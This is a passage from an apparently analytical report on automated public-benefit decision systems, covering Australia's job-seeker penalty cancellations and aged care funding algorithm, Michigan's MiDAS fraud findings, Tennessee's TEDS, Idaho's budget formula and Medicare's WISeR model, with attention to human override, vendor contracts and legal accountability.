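DEWR first briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, nearly five months after the pause. The next day, DEWR published a note saying that in July it had "immediately stopped" cancellations that appeared to be incorrect. The note is accurate about July but does not mention what happened the previous September.

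### The safeguard that Parliament ordered

The 2022 Act that created the discretion also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. The government had agreed to the framework after advocacy groups warned about the risks of automation.

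DEWR drafted the framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt inquiry reported in July 2023, the Secretary postponed the framework to make it consistent with the rules on automated decisions that the government was planning for all agencies. In November 2023, a parliamentary committee urged DEWR to develop it. The Act set no deadline, and the framework was still not in place when the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, more than three years after the Act.

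The Robodebt inquiry was a reason DEWR delayed the framework, a safeguard against the kind of failure the inquiry had investigated. The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR wanted to avoid inconsistent rules, but pointed out that the department could have made the framework and revised it later.

The framework probably would not have protected the 964 people. DEWR told the Ombudsman that its draft mainly put existing protections into law, and those protections had failed to detect the fault. The Ombudsman thought a properly developed version could have reduced the risk. To do so, that version would have had to require checking the software against the Act whenever the Act changed.

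### Deloitte's attempt to follow the law into the code

In December 2024 DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the TCF worked as the law and policy intended. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) drew on documents, interviews and the code. Its reviewers mapped how the process ran and compared the maps with the intended design.

To trace a rule in this way, the reviewer starts with a section of the Act. She finds the policy that interprets it, then the business rule, then the code, and checks that the meaning stays the same at each step. She should also be able to start from any line of code that affects a payment and find the legal authority for it.

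Deloitte could not do this reliably for the TCF. The documents DEWR supplied listed more than 370 business rules but did not consistently tie them to a law or policy. They also mixed rules about people's obligations with rules that had accumulated to keep the software running. DEWR had no complete diagram of the route a person takes through the system. Staff had to work backwards from the code and records to find out how the software had handled one person's case.

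A complete table would have had a row for section 42AF(2), listing the law as "must cancel" and the code as "cancel when the official records the failure". When Parliament changed "must" to "may", the mismatch would have been visible in the table. Somebody would still have had to recognise it as a mismatch, and DEWR's policy team believed nothing needed to change.

The faults that DEWR had already found were mostly of another kind. The Ombudsman's timeline gives their dates.

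| Fault | When DEWR found it | When DEWR fixed it | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, from 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 1,165, together with the next fault |
| Did the same after a policy change in December 2020 | June 2021 | August–September 2023 | See above |
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone after staff had removed a demerit; a result of the earlier fixes | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
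| Moved people into the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete, from 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |

These add up to 1,326 people, the minimum Deloitte gives for what it counts as three defects. Deloitte objects to the word "defect" because the code did what its programmers had written, and the error lay in how people had translated the policy into rules. It was also worried about the code itself, which programmers had changed hastily, often with emergency fixes. They had not always followed the department's own policy on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after each change to check that nothing else has broken. Regression testing is meant to catch faults like the one that came from an earlier repair. Deloitte attributes part of the neglect to a lack of maintenance funding.

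According to Deloitte, two of the defects went undetected for more than five years. The Ombudsman's timeline contradicts this for one of them, since DEWR's IT staff had identified the first fault in April 2020. The staff who checked penalties discovered the consequences only in July 2023, and DEWR then released the fixes within about two months. The three-year delay between the two discoveries is the best evidence in the affair for the separation claim, but the timeline doesn't record whom the IT staff told or whether they realised that people were losing money.

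Deloitte concluded that it could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that some of the works cited in Deloitte's report did not exist. The corrected version, dated 26 September 2025, replaces faulty citations and amends an erroneous summary of *Amato*, the court case that ended Robodebt's averaging. It also discloses that Deloitte used a large language model, which press coverage in October 2025 linked to the errors. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

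False citations are embarrassing in a report on whether rules can be traced to their sources. They weaken its comparisons with academic literature more than its findings about the code, which are based on DEWR's documents and staff. Deloitte maintains that the corrections leave its findings intact. It has an interest in saying so, but DEWR conceded in its reply to the Ombudsman that governance was "fragmented across legal, policy and operations", which supports Deloitte's claim.

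### Which penalties DEWR paused

By August 2025 the Secretary had paused four kinds of penalty:

- cancellations for persistent failures, from 4 July 2024
- cancellations for not getting back in touch within four weeks, from 24 September 2024
- cancellations and waiting periods for refusing or losing a job, from 5 March 2025
- reductions of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures, from 6 March 2025

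Temporary suspensions, which stop a payment until the person complies, were not on this list. A suspension can still leave someone without rent money for a few days.

The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations for persistent failures not resume until the Secretary was satisfied they would comply with the law. Both agencies accepted his recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). Services Australia said cancellations and reductions would stay paused until it and the Secretary were assured that decisions followed the law. DEWR was reviewing each cancellation and had begun arranging compensation.

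The Ombudsman left three questions for a second report: whether the process behind cancellations is fair and reasonable, what part providers play in it, and whether the agencies' remedies are appropriate. These questions go beyond the first investigation, because a system could give officials a real choice about cancelling and still treat people unfairly, for example if a provider gives demerits for appointments that a person could not have attended.

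### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home, which began in November 2025, subsidises services that help older Australians stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. *Aged Care Single Assessment System* from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reports that assessment organisations received five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in December 2024. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical staff can complete home support assessments, but comprehensive assessments require a clinical assessor.

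Two algorithms then process the answers. One assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, worth between $10,731 and $78,106 a year. The other assigns a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money. The funding algorithm follows fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains that experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. It argues that the designers should instead have studied which levels of care led to good results for which people, and that there is no public evidence that they did.

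In a simplified, invented example, the answers to an assessment interview add up to a score, with 60 to 69 points giving level 5 and 70 to 79 giving level 6. A woman with Parkinson's disease has her interview on a good day and scores 69. Her assessor knows how quickly the disease can progress and believes she needs level 6. Assessors could once override such a result, but the government removed that power for the November 2025 launch. The assessor can now write a support plan and approve some services, but only within level 5.

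A delegate, an official with the legal power to decide, formally makes the decision but signs a result that the algorithm has fixed. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include internal notes on the override from February 2026. The notes describe delegates making decisions under the Aged Care Act while classifying people by criteria set in the rules.

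### The case for a fixed result

The department argues that aged care money is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. This argument is serious because moving one person up a level can cost as much as $20,000 a year, nearly enough to support two people at level 1. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If assessors raised levels freely within a fixed budget, they would lengthen the wait for people further back in the queue, whom they would never have to meet.

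Overrides would also be granted unequally. A woman whose daughter is a nurse might argue her way to level 6, while a man with the same needs who lives alone and dislikes complaining stays at level 5. Dutch officials used their discretion to give a student less because she could sew her own clothes. A fixed rule at least gives two people with the same answers the same funding.

As evidence of testing, the department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that led to changes in the funding algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report 2023* (2024) describes a trial of a prototype between April and July 2023. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions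 of the tool and an earlier law. Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the department could have trialled the assessment questions without testing the rules that convert answers into funding.

A reported underspend weakens the budget argument. A member of parliament told the House that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year, and the minister attributed the shortfall to providers that could not expand fast enough. If the minister was right, staff were scarcer than money. Some rationing would remain, because a higher level for one person could still take a carer's hours away from somebody else.

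A fixed rule is also only as consistent as the answers that go into it. An assessor must still decide whether a person can wash "with some help" or "with a lot of help". If she expects the algorithm to give the person too little, she can choose the more serious answer. Removing the override may have moved some discretion into the questionnaire, where it is harder to see.

Critics can exaggerate as well. The Hindustan Times article points out that the IAT combines 11 separate tools, each with an error rate, and says that the errors compound. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out. Suppose each tool is typically wrong by one point and the scores are added:

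typical error of the total = √11 × 1 ≈ 3.3 points, not 11

If all the errors had the same cause, such as a proud person playing down every difficulty, the total would be wrong by closer to 11 points. An assessor who was in the room with the person is well placed to notice this, but the rules stop her from correcting the level.

### What people who asked for a review found out

An older person who disagrees with the result can ask the department for an internal review. About 800 people had done so since the new system began, according to the Hindustan Times article, and Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of some of these reviews. Both articles appeared during the Ombudsman's investigation, which he announced in mid-April 2026, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

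| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Department upheld the decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed the decision in 132 (59%) of the 224 reviews that ended with a ruling on it. This high rate doesn't measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it. Reviewers can also change a result for several reasons. If they must follow the same rules, they presumably cannot replace a level just because they think it is clinically wrong, and many successful reviews may have corrected answers that an assessor had entered badly.

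Almost as many people withdrew as received a ruling. Some of those who withdrew may have obtained a new assessment, and others may have given up. People often do not know how the algorithm scored them, so it is hard for them to identify errors in the score. The woman with 69 points would have a much better chance if she knew from her letter that she was one point short.

### The findings of 26 October 2026

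The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received the wrong level. The French site Socialmag (2026) reports that one family complained to him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite serious needs. An assessor might want to override the algorithm in such a case, but one case can't establish how many people need an override.

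According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that the department had not understood "key components of the legal framework it created" and might still not understand them. Officials clearly meant to standardise the results, but they may not have worked out what legal powers that left to the people who sign the decisions. Ruling out human judgement may therefore not have been a considered choice.

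He also found that the public could not learn how the tool turned answers into results, and he called it a "technological black box". The rules are fixed, so the department could have published them at any time. It released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. He welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and published business rules, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

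The ombudsman also found that the department did not enforce the quality-control terms in its contracts with assessment organisations or verify that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report. If an unqualified assessor enters a wrong answer, the calculation uses it, and without an override, a better-qualified colleague who notices the odd result cannot replace that result. Neglecting these checks weakened the department's argument for consistency, which depends on them.

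The department also made too little use of complaints to find faults. Complaints were one of the few sources of information about mistakes, because assessors could not change results they disagreed with. An override would also have helped the department find faults. If assessors in one region had raised the level of every third person with dementia, their changes would have suggested where the algorithm was going wrong.

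### A review route and a Senate bill

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to an existing process for escalating complex cases.

That process seems to be the one the government announced in July 2026, under which assessors refer a result to the department. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

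Neither route lets the assessor make the decision. This allows a small central team to treat similar cases alike and monitor the cost. But the assessor who met the woman with Parkinson's disease must persuade someone who hasn't met her, while she waits. Anderson doubted that referral to the department was enough. Diseases that get worse quickly are common among people who need home care, so a strict reading of "exceptional" could exclude many of the cases that prompted the complaints.

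The opposition wants to let people override the result at the first step again, and its health spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. In November 2026 a cross-party Senate committee recommended changing the law immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment.

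### Judgement required and judgement forbidden

The TCF would fail a test that compared its code with the law, because the word "may" in the Act made cancellation discretionary and the software cancelled every time. The IAT could pass the same test, because the rules set the funding criteria and gave assessors no authority to depart from them. Better links between lawyers and programmers would probably have prevented the 964 unlawful cancellations. In aged care, those links could have produced software that followed the rules perfectly and still left the woman with 69 points at level 5.

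The separation claim therefore explains the TCF much better than it explains the IAT. In aged care, the government deliberately stopped assessors from overriding the result, and was willing to defend its reason publicly. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. The comparison is fair in that people cannot challenge a calculation, but Robodebt's officials had advice that their method was unlawful, whereas the Ombudsman's complaint about the IAT is partly that the law itself rules out an override.

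Stopping the two systems would also have different effects. When DEWR paused cancellations, people kept their payments, but if the health department switched off the funding algorithm without a replacement, older people would no longer be assigned funding levels. An override for individual cases is therefore more valuable in aged care, where a general halt would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

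The TCF also shows why the Senate's bill may not be enough by itself. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over cancellations, but they did not use it for 27 months because their screens and instructions stayed the same. An override in aged care would need a place in the software to enter a different level, guidance on when to do so, and assessors with the clinical training to justify it. The department has not checked that all assessors have the qualifications it already requires.

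## American court and audit records on systems built by vendors

In the United States, private companies build and maintain much of the software that determines who receives benefits. Failures of these systems seldom lead to public inquiries like those in Australia and the Netherlands, so much of the evidence comes from lawsuits and state audits.

People who sue can use discovery to demand documents and question officials under oath before trial. Lawyers have used it to obtain contracts, specifications, internal emails and software logs. Auditors can count errors across many cases, while a lawsuit usually examines a few in detail.

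Lawsuits give a skewed picture, though. Most people never sue, judges can seal documents that a vendor considers confidential, and a settlement usually ends a case before anyone rules on the facts. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithms, of which 120 had ended. Challengers had won 102 of those, or 85%, a rate far too high to represent everyone with a complaint. They won 93% of the cases in which they had obtained some evidence about the system, but only one of the 11 in which they had none.

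Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. His coding may also widen it. In borderline cases, he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the software, and people who can do that already have a stronger case.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency put the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) into use in October 2013. FAST Enterprises, a software company, built it, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions managed the project. A ruling from December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how a mismatch became a fraud finding:

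1. MiDAS found a difference between an employer's wage records and what a person had claimed. Staff could also open a case, for example after an employer objected to a claim.
2. The software sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen online letters had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14.
3. If no answer came, the agency's decision rules, which it called "logic trees", required a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person wrote that she had not meant to give false information.
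4. MiDAS sent out notices that stopped any current benefits and demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the software demanded payment with interest and then intercepted her tax refunds. The agency could also take money from her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no programming to establish. The new questionnaire didn't help much, because it left out the earlier version's facts about the accusation and its warning that silence would count against the person.

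Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits until June 2013 and had agreed to online letters. Her former employer said she had quit voluntarily, which could make her ineligible. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. The email did not indicate that the message was important, and she had not claimed for almost a year. She did not answer. In May 2015 the agency decided that she had committed fraud:

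overpayment: $7,095

penalty: 4 × $7,095 = $28,380

total: $35,475

(The court's opinion gives the total as $34,475, which does not match its own figures.)

Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and had not read letters in her account, so she was partly responsible for missing the notice. But the agency treated an unread message as proof that she had lied. It treated unread paper mail the same way. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's notices to her former address, and the post office returned several later letters. The agency still took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

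MiDAS averaged income, as Robodebt did. Khadija Cole's file showed her earning exactly $733.45 every week for 13 weeks. The software used this figure to calculate an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. CSG had recommended averaging for cases where the employer did not respond and the person gave no credible figures.

### Staff who followed the same rules

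FAST and CSG argued that human examiners had decided most of these cases and that "auto-adjudication" was a myth. Logs obtained for the lawsuit cast doubt on this. When MiDAS moved a case from one stage to the next, it entered "batch" instead of an employee's name. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the log listed "batch" for the final stages, which were completed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

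The court did not think it mattered much whether staff handled a case, because they had to apply the same logic trees as the software. An examiner who saw an unanswered questionnaire was supposed to find fraud, as the software did, without using her own judgement.

CSG had proposed a slightly better design, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have taken less work. But CSG also helped draft the request for bids, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", and the agency bought such a system.

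A desire to save money and suspicion of claimants probably explain part of this choice. CSG had advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive, though that reluctance may have been the agency's best safeguard.

Some employees did see problems. In a 2021 ruling on which defendants should go to trial, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the district court examined what employees knew and what they could do. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". As a defendant, he had a reason to say so, and the record does not establish which director received the advice.

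Debra Singleton, who ran the collections unit, could not stop a collection. When people called her unit to dispute a fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. Another unit prepared the files of people who had gone bankrupt, so that the state's lawyers could oppose cancelling the debt, but it had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

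These units closely fit the separation claim because they dealt with the consequences of a rule they could neither examine nor change. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, fits it less well because she received updates on MiDAS at least every two weeks and could approve changes to it. She testified that she knew of no real problems until staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. She had automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, about 16 months after she took over.

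In September 2015 the federal labour department told the agency that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. The agency had already stopped letting its system do this, but it replied that its staff had found no such limit in the rules. The department formally found the practice unlawful that November.

### What the error rates count

The agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff and withdrew about 93% of them. Press reports often say, based on this review, that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. The agency later reviewed a larger number of findings, including some in which staff had taken some part, and found lower error rates.

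| Figure | Cases it covers | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | The first 22,427 computer-only findings that the agency reviewed | The agency withdrew the fraud finding |
| 85% | All 40,195 computer-only findings it eventually reviewed | The same |
| 44% | 22,589 findings in which staff took some part | The same |
| About 92% | Findings that people appealed, as counted by the state's Auditor General | The fraud finding did not survive the appeal |

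The agency's final review and the appeal figures measure different groups. As with the Australian aged care reviews, people who appeal tend to have stronger cases, so the 92% appeal figure could easily have been much higher than the rate for everyone else. But the Michigan agency's review covered cases that nobody had selected for their merits, and it produced nearly the same result. Together, the two figures are stronger evidence than either alone.

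These percentages don't measure how many people owed nothing, because someone who misreported her wages by mistake may have been overpaid without committing fraud. Mendyk conceded that she had reported a wrong amount but denied doing so intentionally. Without the fraud finding, she would still have owed the overpayment, but not the $22,702 penalty.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that staff prevented some errors, but it doesn't show how many, because the cases they handled may have been stronger to begin with. A process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44% of the time is far too inaccurate to justify taking five times the overpayment from them.

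From August 2015, Michigan staff had to decide whether a person had committed fraud. The state settled an earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collections and review old findings. It then passed a law against basing a fraud finding only on a discrepancy identified by a computer. The law matters more than the extra staff, because an examiner who must look for evidence of intent can reach a different result from the software.

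### Who paid

People whose money the state had taken brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that many of them had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from the day the state took their money, not from the day it issued a notice. This mattered because many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund. In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that they could claim damages from the state for violating the state constitution, and later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million.

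Cahoo and four others had sued the vendors and individual officials instead. In 2021 the district court dismissed the claims against Singleton and two other managers, who had not approved the policies. It kept Geskey, Moffett-Massey, FAST and CSG in the case.

FAST mainly argued that it had only built what the agency ordered. The court thought FAST might have had little control over the policies, but FAST had promised that its letter templates would meet legal requirements and could have foreseen what the system would do. CSG had never operated MiDAS, but had recommended averaging income and helped write the specification. The court decided only that both companies might be liable, and left the disputed facts for a trial.

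The two officials then won on appeal. Qualified immunity protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown such a violation. The lower court had refused to let them sue on behalf of a class, and each of the four had had several chances to respond before losing money. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that the panel was split and sharply criticised the software.

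The appeal did not decide whether FAST or CSG was liable. As a result of the two lawsuits, the state had to pay, but the two officials with the most influence over the policy did not. An official who expects taxpayers to cover the cost has less reason to act quickly on a warning, although the prospect of years in court surely has some effect.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

TennCare is Tennessee's version of Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance for people on low incomes and people with disabilities. Deloitte, the consultancy that reviewed Australia's penalty system for job seekers, designed and built TennCare's eligibility software, TEDS, and still maintains it. TennCare began using TEDS statewide in May 2019. Unlike either of the old systems, TEDS could gather data from many agencies and approve some applications overnight.

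A group of people who had lost coverage sued TennCare's director, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee heard the case in November 2023. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the court ruled for them on most issues, at least in part. It found that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution's guarantee of due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

One group of defects affected people who had once received a federal disability payment. These people can keep Medicaid under several special categories, each with its own way of counting income. TEDS did not reliably load the data that showed who belonged in these categories. Until 2020, workers had to search for it in another part of the system, and they often didn't.

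Michael Hill qualified for coverage under a category that does not count certain Social Security income. When TennCare moved his record to TEDS, the software put him in a different category that counts more of it. The software then calculated that his income was too high and began terminating his coverage. His sister appealed in May 2019, and lawyers sent proof of the correct category in June. TennCare did not correct the error until April 2020.

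The TEDS letters made the fault harder to find because they contained false information, whereas the MiDAS letters had contained too little. Every TEDS notice of decision included the sentence "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." The software inserted it whether or not it had checked the right categories. Hill's sister reasonably took it to mean that TennCare had checked the category he belonged in.

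TEDS also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family, because both had the same case number in the old system. It sent her letters to the wrong address, and when she did not reply it cancelled coverage for her and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had approved. TennCare could not identify the other people it had placed in the wrong household, so it waited for them to appeal or apply again, which families could not do in time if their letters had gone to the wrong address.

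TennCare sent more than 179,000 people a notice that cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the rule that applied to them. Kimberly Hagan, the official in charge of eligibility, admitted that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare kept the general citation for more than three years after finishing its new rules because she and her colleagues considered other software changes more urgent.

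Hagan had the final say over the design of TEDS and every update. She knew about the faulty citation and could order a correction, so a separation between human oversight and technical controls doesn't explain that error. It explains the merged households much better, since nobody at TennCare could tell which records were wrong.

Workers also continued to make mistakes. In 2023 one wrongly tried to end a man's coverage because she looked for his category in only one place. Another cancelled coverage for a paralysed man who needed 11 hours of nursing a day. TennCare could have reduced the first kind of error by putting the category where staff normally looked.

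TennCare corrected some faults during the case. From 2020 it asked the federal government to confirm that a person's disability payments had stopped before relying on that information, and it replaced the general citation in December 2022. But the judge wrote that the agency "sat on its hands for months" before fixing systemwide errors, according to WKMS (2024). He ruled that TennCare had broken the law and left the remedy for later, including whether the state could afford what the plaintiffs wanted. The plaintiffs had not asked for damages.

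Deloitte was not a defendant. In July 2026 it held a ten-year Tennessee contract worth $1.12 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Medicaid Denials Hit Disabled Americans as $768 Million Deloitte Systems Fail*. At least 25 states have hired the company to build or run benefit systems. By January 2027, states must start checking, for many Medicaid recipients, whether they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Most states plan to have their existing vendors program the new rule.

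### How Idaho had to reveal a formula

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home. In 2011 many people's budgets fell, some steeply, although their needs had not changed. When they asked why, the state's health department said the figures came from a formula that was a trade secret.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on their behalf in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. It argued that people have a right to challenge a cut in their benefits and can't do so without knowing how the state calculated it. This argument applied whether or not the formula was sound. The court agreed, and the department had to disclose the formula, which let the plaintiffs' experts examine it.

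They found that the formula rested on a statistical analysis of past spending, which the state had used to estimate how much each answer in a needs assessment added to the cost of a person's care. But many of the records were incomplete or plainly wrong, and the state had discarded most of them before making its estimates. A formula based on a small and unusual group can easily produce absurd results. For instance, it might subtract $2,000 from the budget of someone who needs help getting dressed, because the few such people left in the data happened to live with relatives who helped them for free.

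In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. Under a later settlement, the state had to develop a new method.

Officials used a number they could not explain, and the claim of secrecy kept outsiders from explaining it to them. Nobody in the department seems to have knowingly hidden a bad formula. Publishing the formula in 2011 would have let a statistician find the problem within weeks, but it took about four years of litigation to get a ruling on it.

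### What the contracts left out

On paper, the state owns the rules. Michigan's agency supplied the logic trees and had exclusive control over them, according to its own witness. In Tennessee, Hagan made the final decisions. Deloitte says that states own these systems and that it builds them to the states' specifications.

It was much less clear who had to check that the rules were lawful, so each party could assume that another had done it. FAST told Michigan that its product would comply with state and federal law, but when people sued, it argued that the agency had been responsible for compliance. CSG's chief executive said his company had no part in judging legality. Geskey, whose unit reviewed the forms, said he had not personally checked whether some of them were legally sufficient. The agency's legal department did review the forms, but the manager who sent them there could not recall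 anyone discussing whether they gave people a fair hearing.

The contracts also shaped what a vendor had to report. CSG had to provide "independent oversight, monitoring, and reporting" on whatever was critical to delivering the project on time. It could have reported truthfully every month that MiDAS was on schedule and within budget while the software wrongly accused thousands of people. After the launch, FAST had to keep the system doing "what it's expected to do", and the agency expected it to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. Even if a FAST employee had noticed that most of these findings were false, the software would have been working as ordered, so there would have been no defect to report.

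In its review of the Australian penalty system, Deloitte objected to the word "defect" for the same reason. A contract can avoid the problem by defining a defect as a result that unlawfully harms people, whatever the specification says. Some model contract clauses move toward this definition. But the customer still has to enforce the terms, and Australia's health department did not enforce the quality-control terms in its aged care contracts.

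A state choosing a vendor may know little about faults in that vendor's systems elsewhere. In 2017, when Arkansas asked Deloitte about problems in other states, the company replied that it did not believe it had needed a formal "corrective action plan" for any eligibility system in five years, according to ArcaMax. The answer did not include how often those systems had gone wrong. Arkansas awarded Deloitte a $345 million contract, and a former eligibility specialist in the state said the resulting system "had a lot of bugs".

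*Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) reports that repairs can be costly and take years. Under a typical software contract, the vendor pays to correct its own coding errors and the customer pays for changes to the specification, so the state pays if a fault is classified as a change. A caseworker who reports a wrongly coded rule may start a dispute over who should pay, and the repair must then compete with the other changes the state wants. The 179,000 notices in Tennessee show how long a known fault can wait for repair, even when the official setting the priorities understands that it is unlawful.

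A state can also order a correction without admitting a general problem. In January 2025 Michigan asked Deloitte to change its Medicaid software after advocates complained that it was putting eligible people into a limited family planning programme. In 2026 the state said it was not aware of any widespread or systemic issues, and Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies" that routinely denied coverage to people with disabilities. Neither statement rules out many individual errors. Both make it less likely that people who have already lost coverage will hear that the software may have been at fault.

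### Paying vendors from refused care

The contracts in Michigan and Tennessee gave vendors little reason to look for wrongful decisions, and a newer federal programme gives companies a direct financial interest in refusing care. In January 2026, Medicare, the national health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. When a company refuses a request and the patient does not get the treatment, the company receives a share of Medicare's savings, adjusted for the quality of its work.

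Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 15% of the savings and wrongly refuses 100 treatments worth $10,000 each. Thirty doctors resubmit their requests and succeed, and the other 70 give up.

70 × $10,000 × 15% = $105,000

The company earns nothing from the 30 who persisted and $105,000 from the 70 who did not. The basic payment would be the same for 70 correct refusals, so only the quality adjustment can distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

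The federal agency that runs Medicare defends the model by saying that it chose treatments with a history of fraud or waste and did not change what Medicare covers. It also says that a licensed clinician, not the software, must make any decision to refuse, that doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and that poor performance reduces a company's pay.

The argument about waste is a good one, because doctors who bill Medicare for each treatment earn money from unnecessary ones. Leaving the decision entirely to them also risks waste. Requiring a clinician is less reassuring, because the clinician works for a company that profits from refusals. Michigan's examiners show that a human decision offers little protection when the employer has already settled the answer. Whether that happens here depends on how many cases the clinicians must handle and how freely they can approve them.

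The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the programme, sued the government for its records in March 2026. On 27 October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the group was publishing more than 800 further pages. They write that earlier documents showed delays, refusals, disorder in the programme's operation and reports of harm to patients. These are serious warnings less than a year after the programme began, but the reports of harm are unconfirmed and don't show what share of refusals was wrong.

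Medicare could measure that share by asking independent clinicians to re-examine a random sample of refusals. The sample should include requests that doctors never resubmitted, because counting only contested refusals would leave out the 70 patients in the example whose doctors gave up, and the company made its money from those patients.

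## Experiments and field studies of human review and of turning law into code

Michigan's examiners had to follow the same logic trees as the software, so the lawsuits are poor evidence of what reviewers do when they are free to disagree. Experiments and field studies are better evidence, and they can replace the earlier guess that reviewers catch half of the wrong flags. Other research concerns the stage before review, when programmers turn a statute into code and may unintentionally get it wrong.

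### Deference to machines and to experts

Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether reviewers who accept a wrong result trust machines in particular or would accept the same advice from anyone. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

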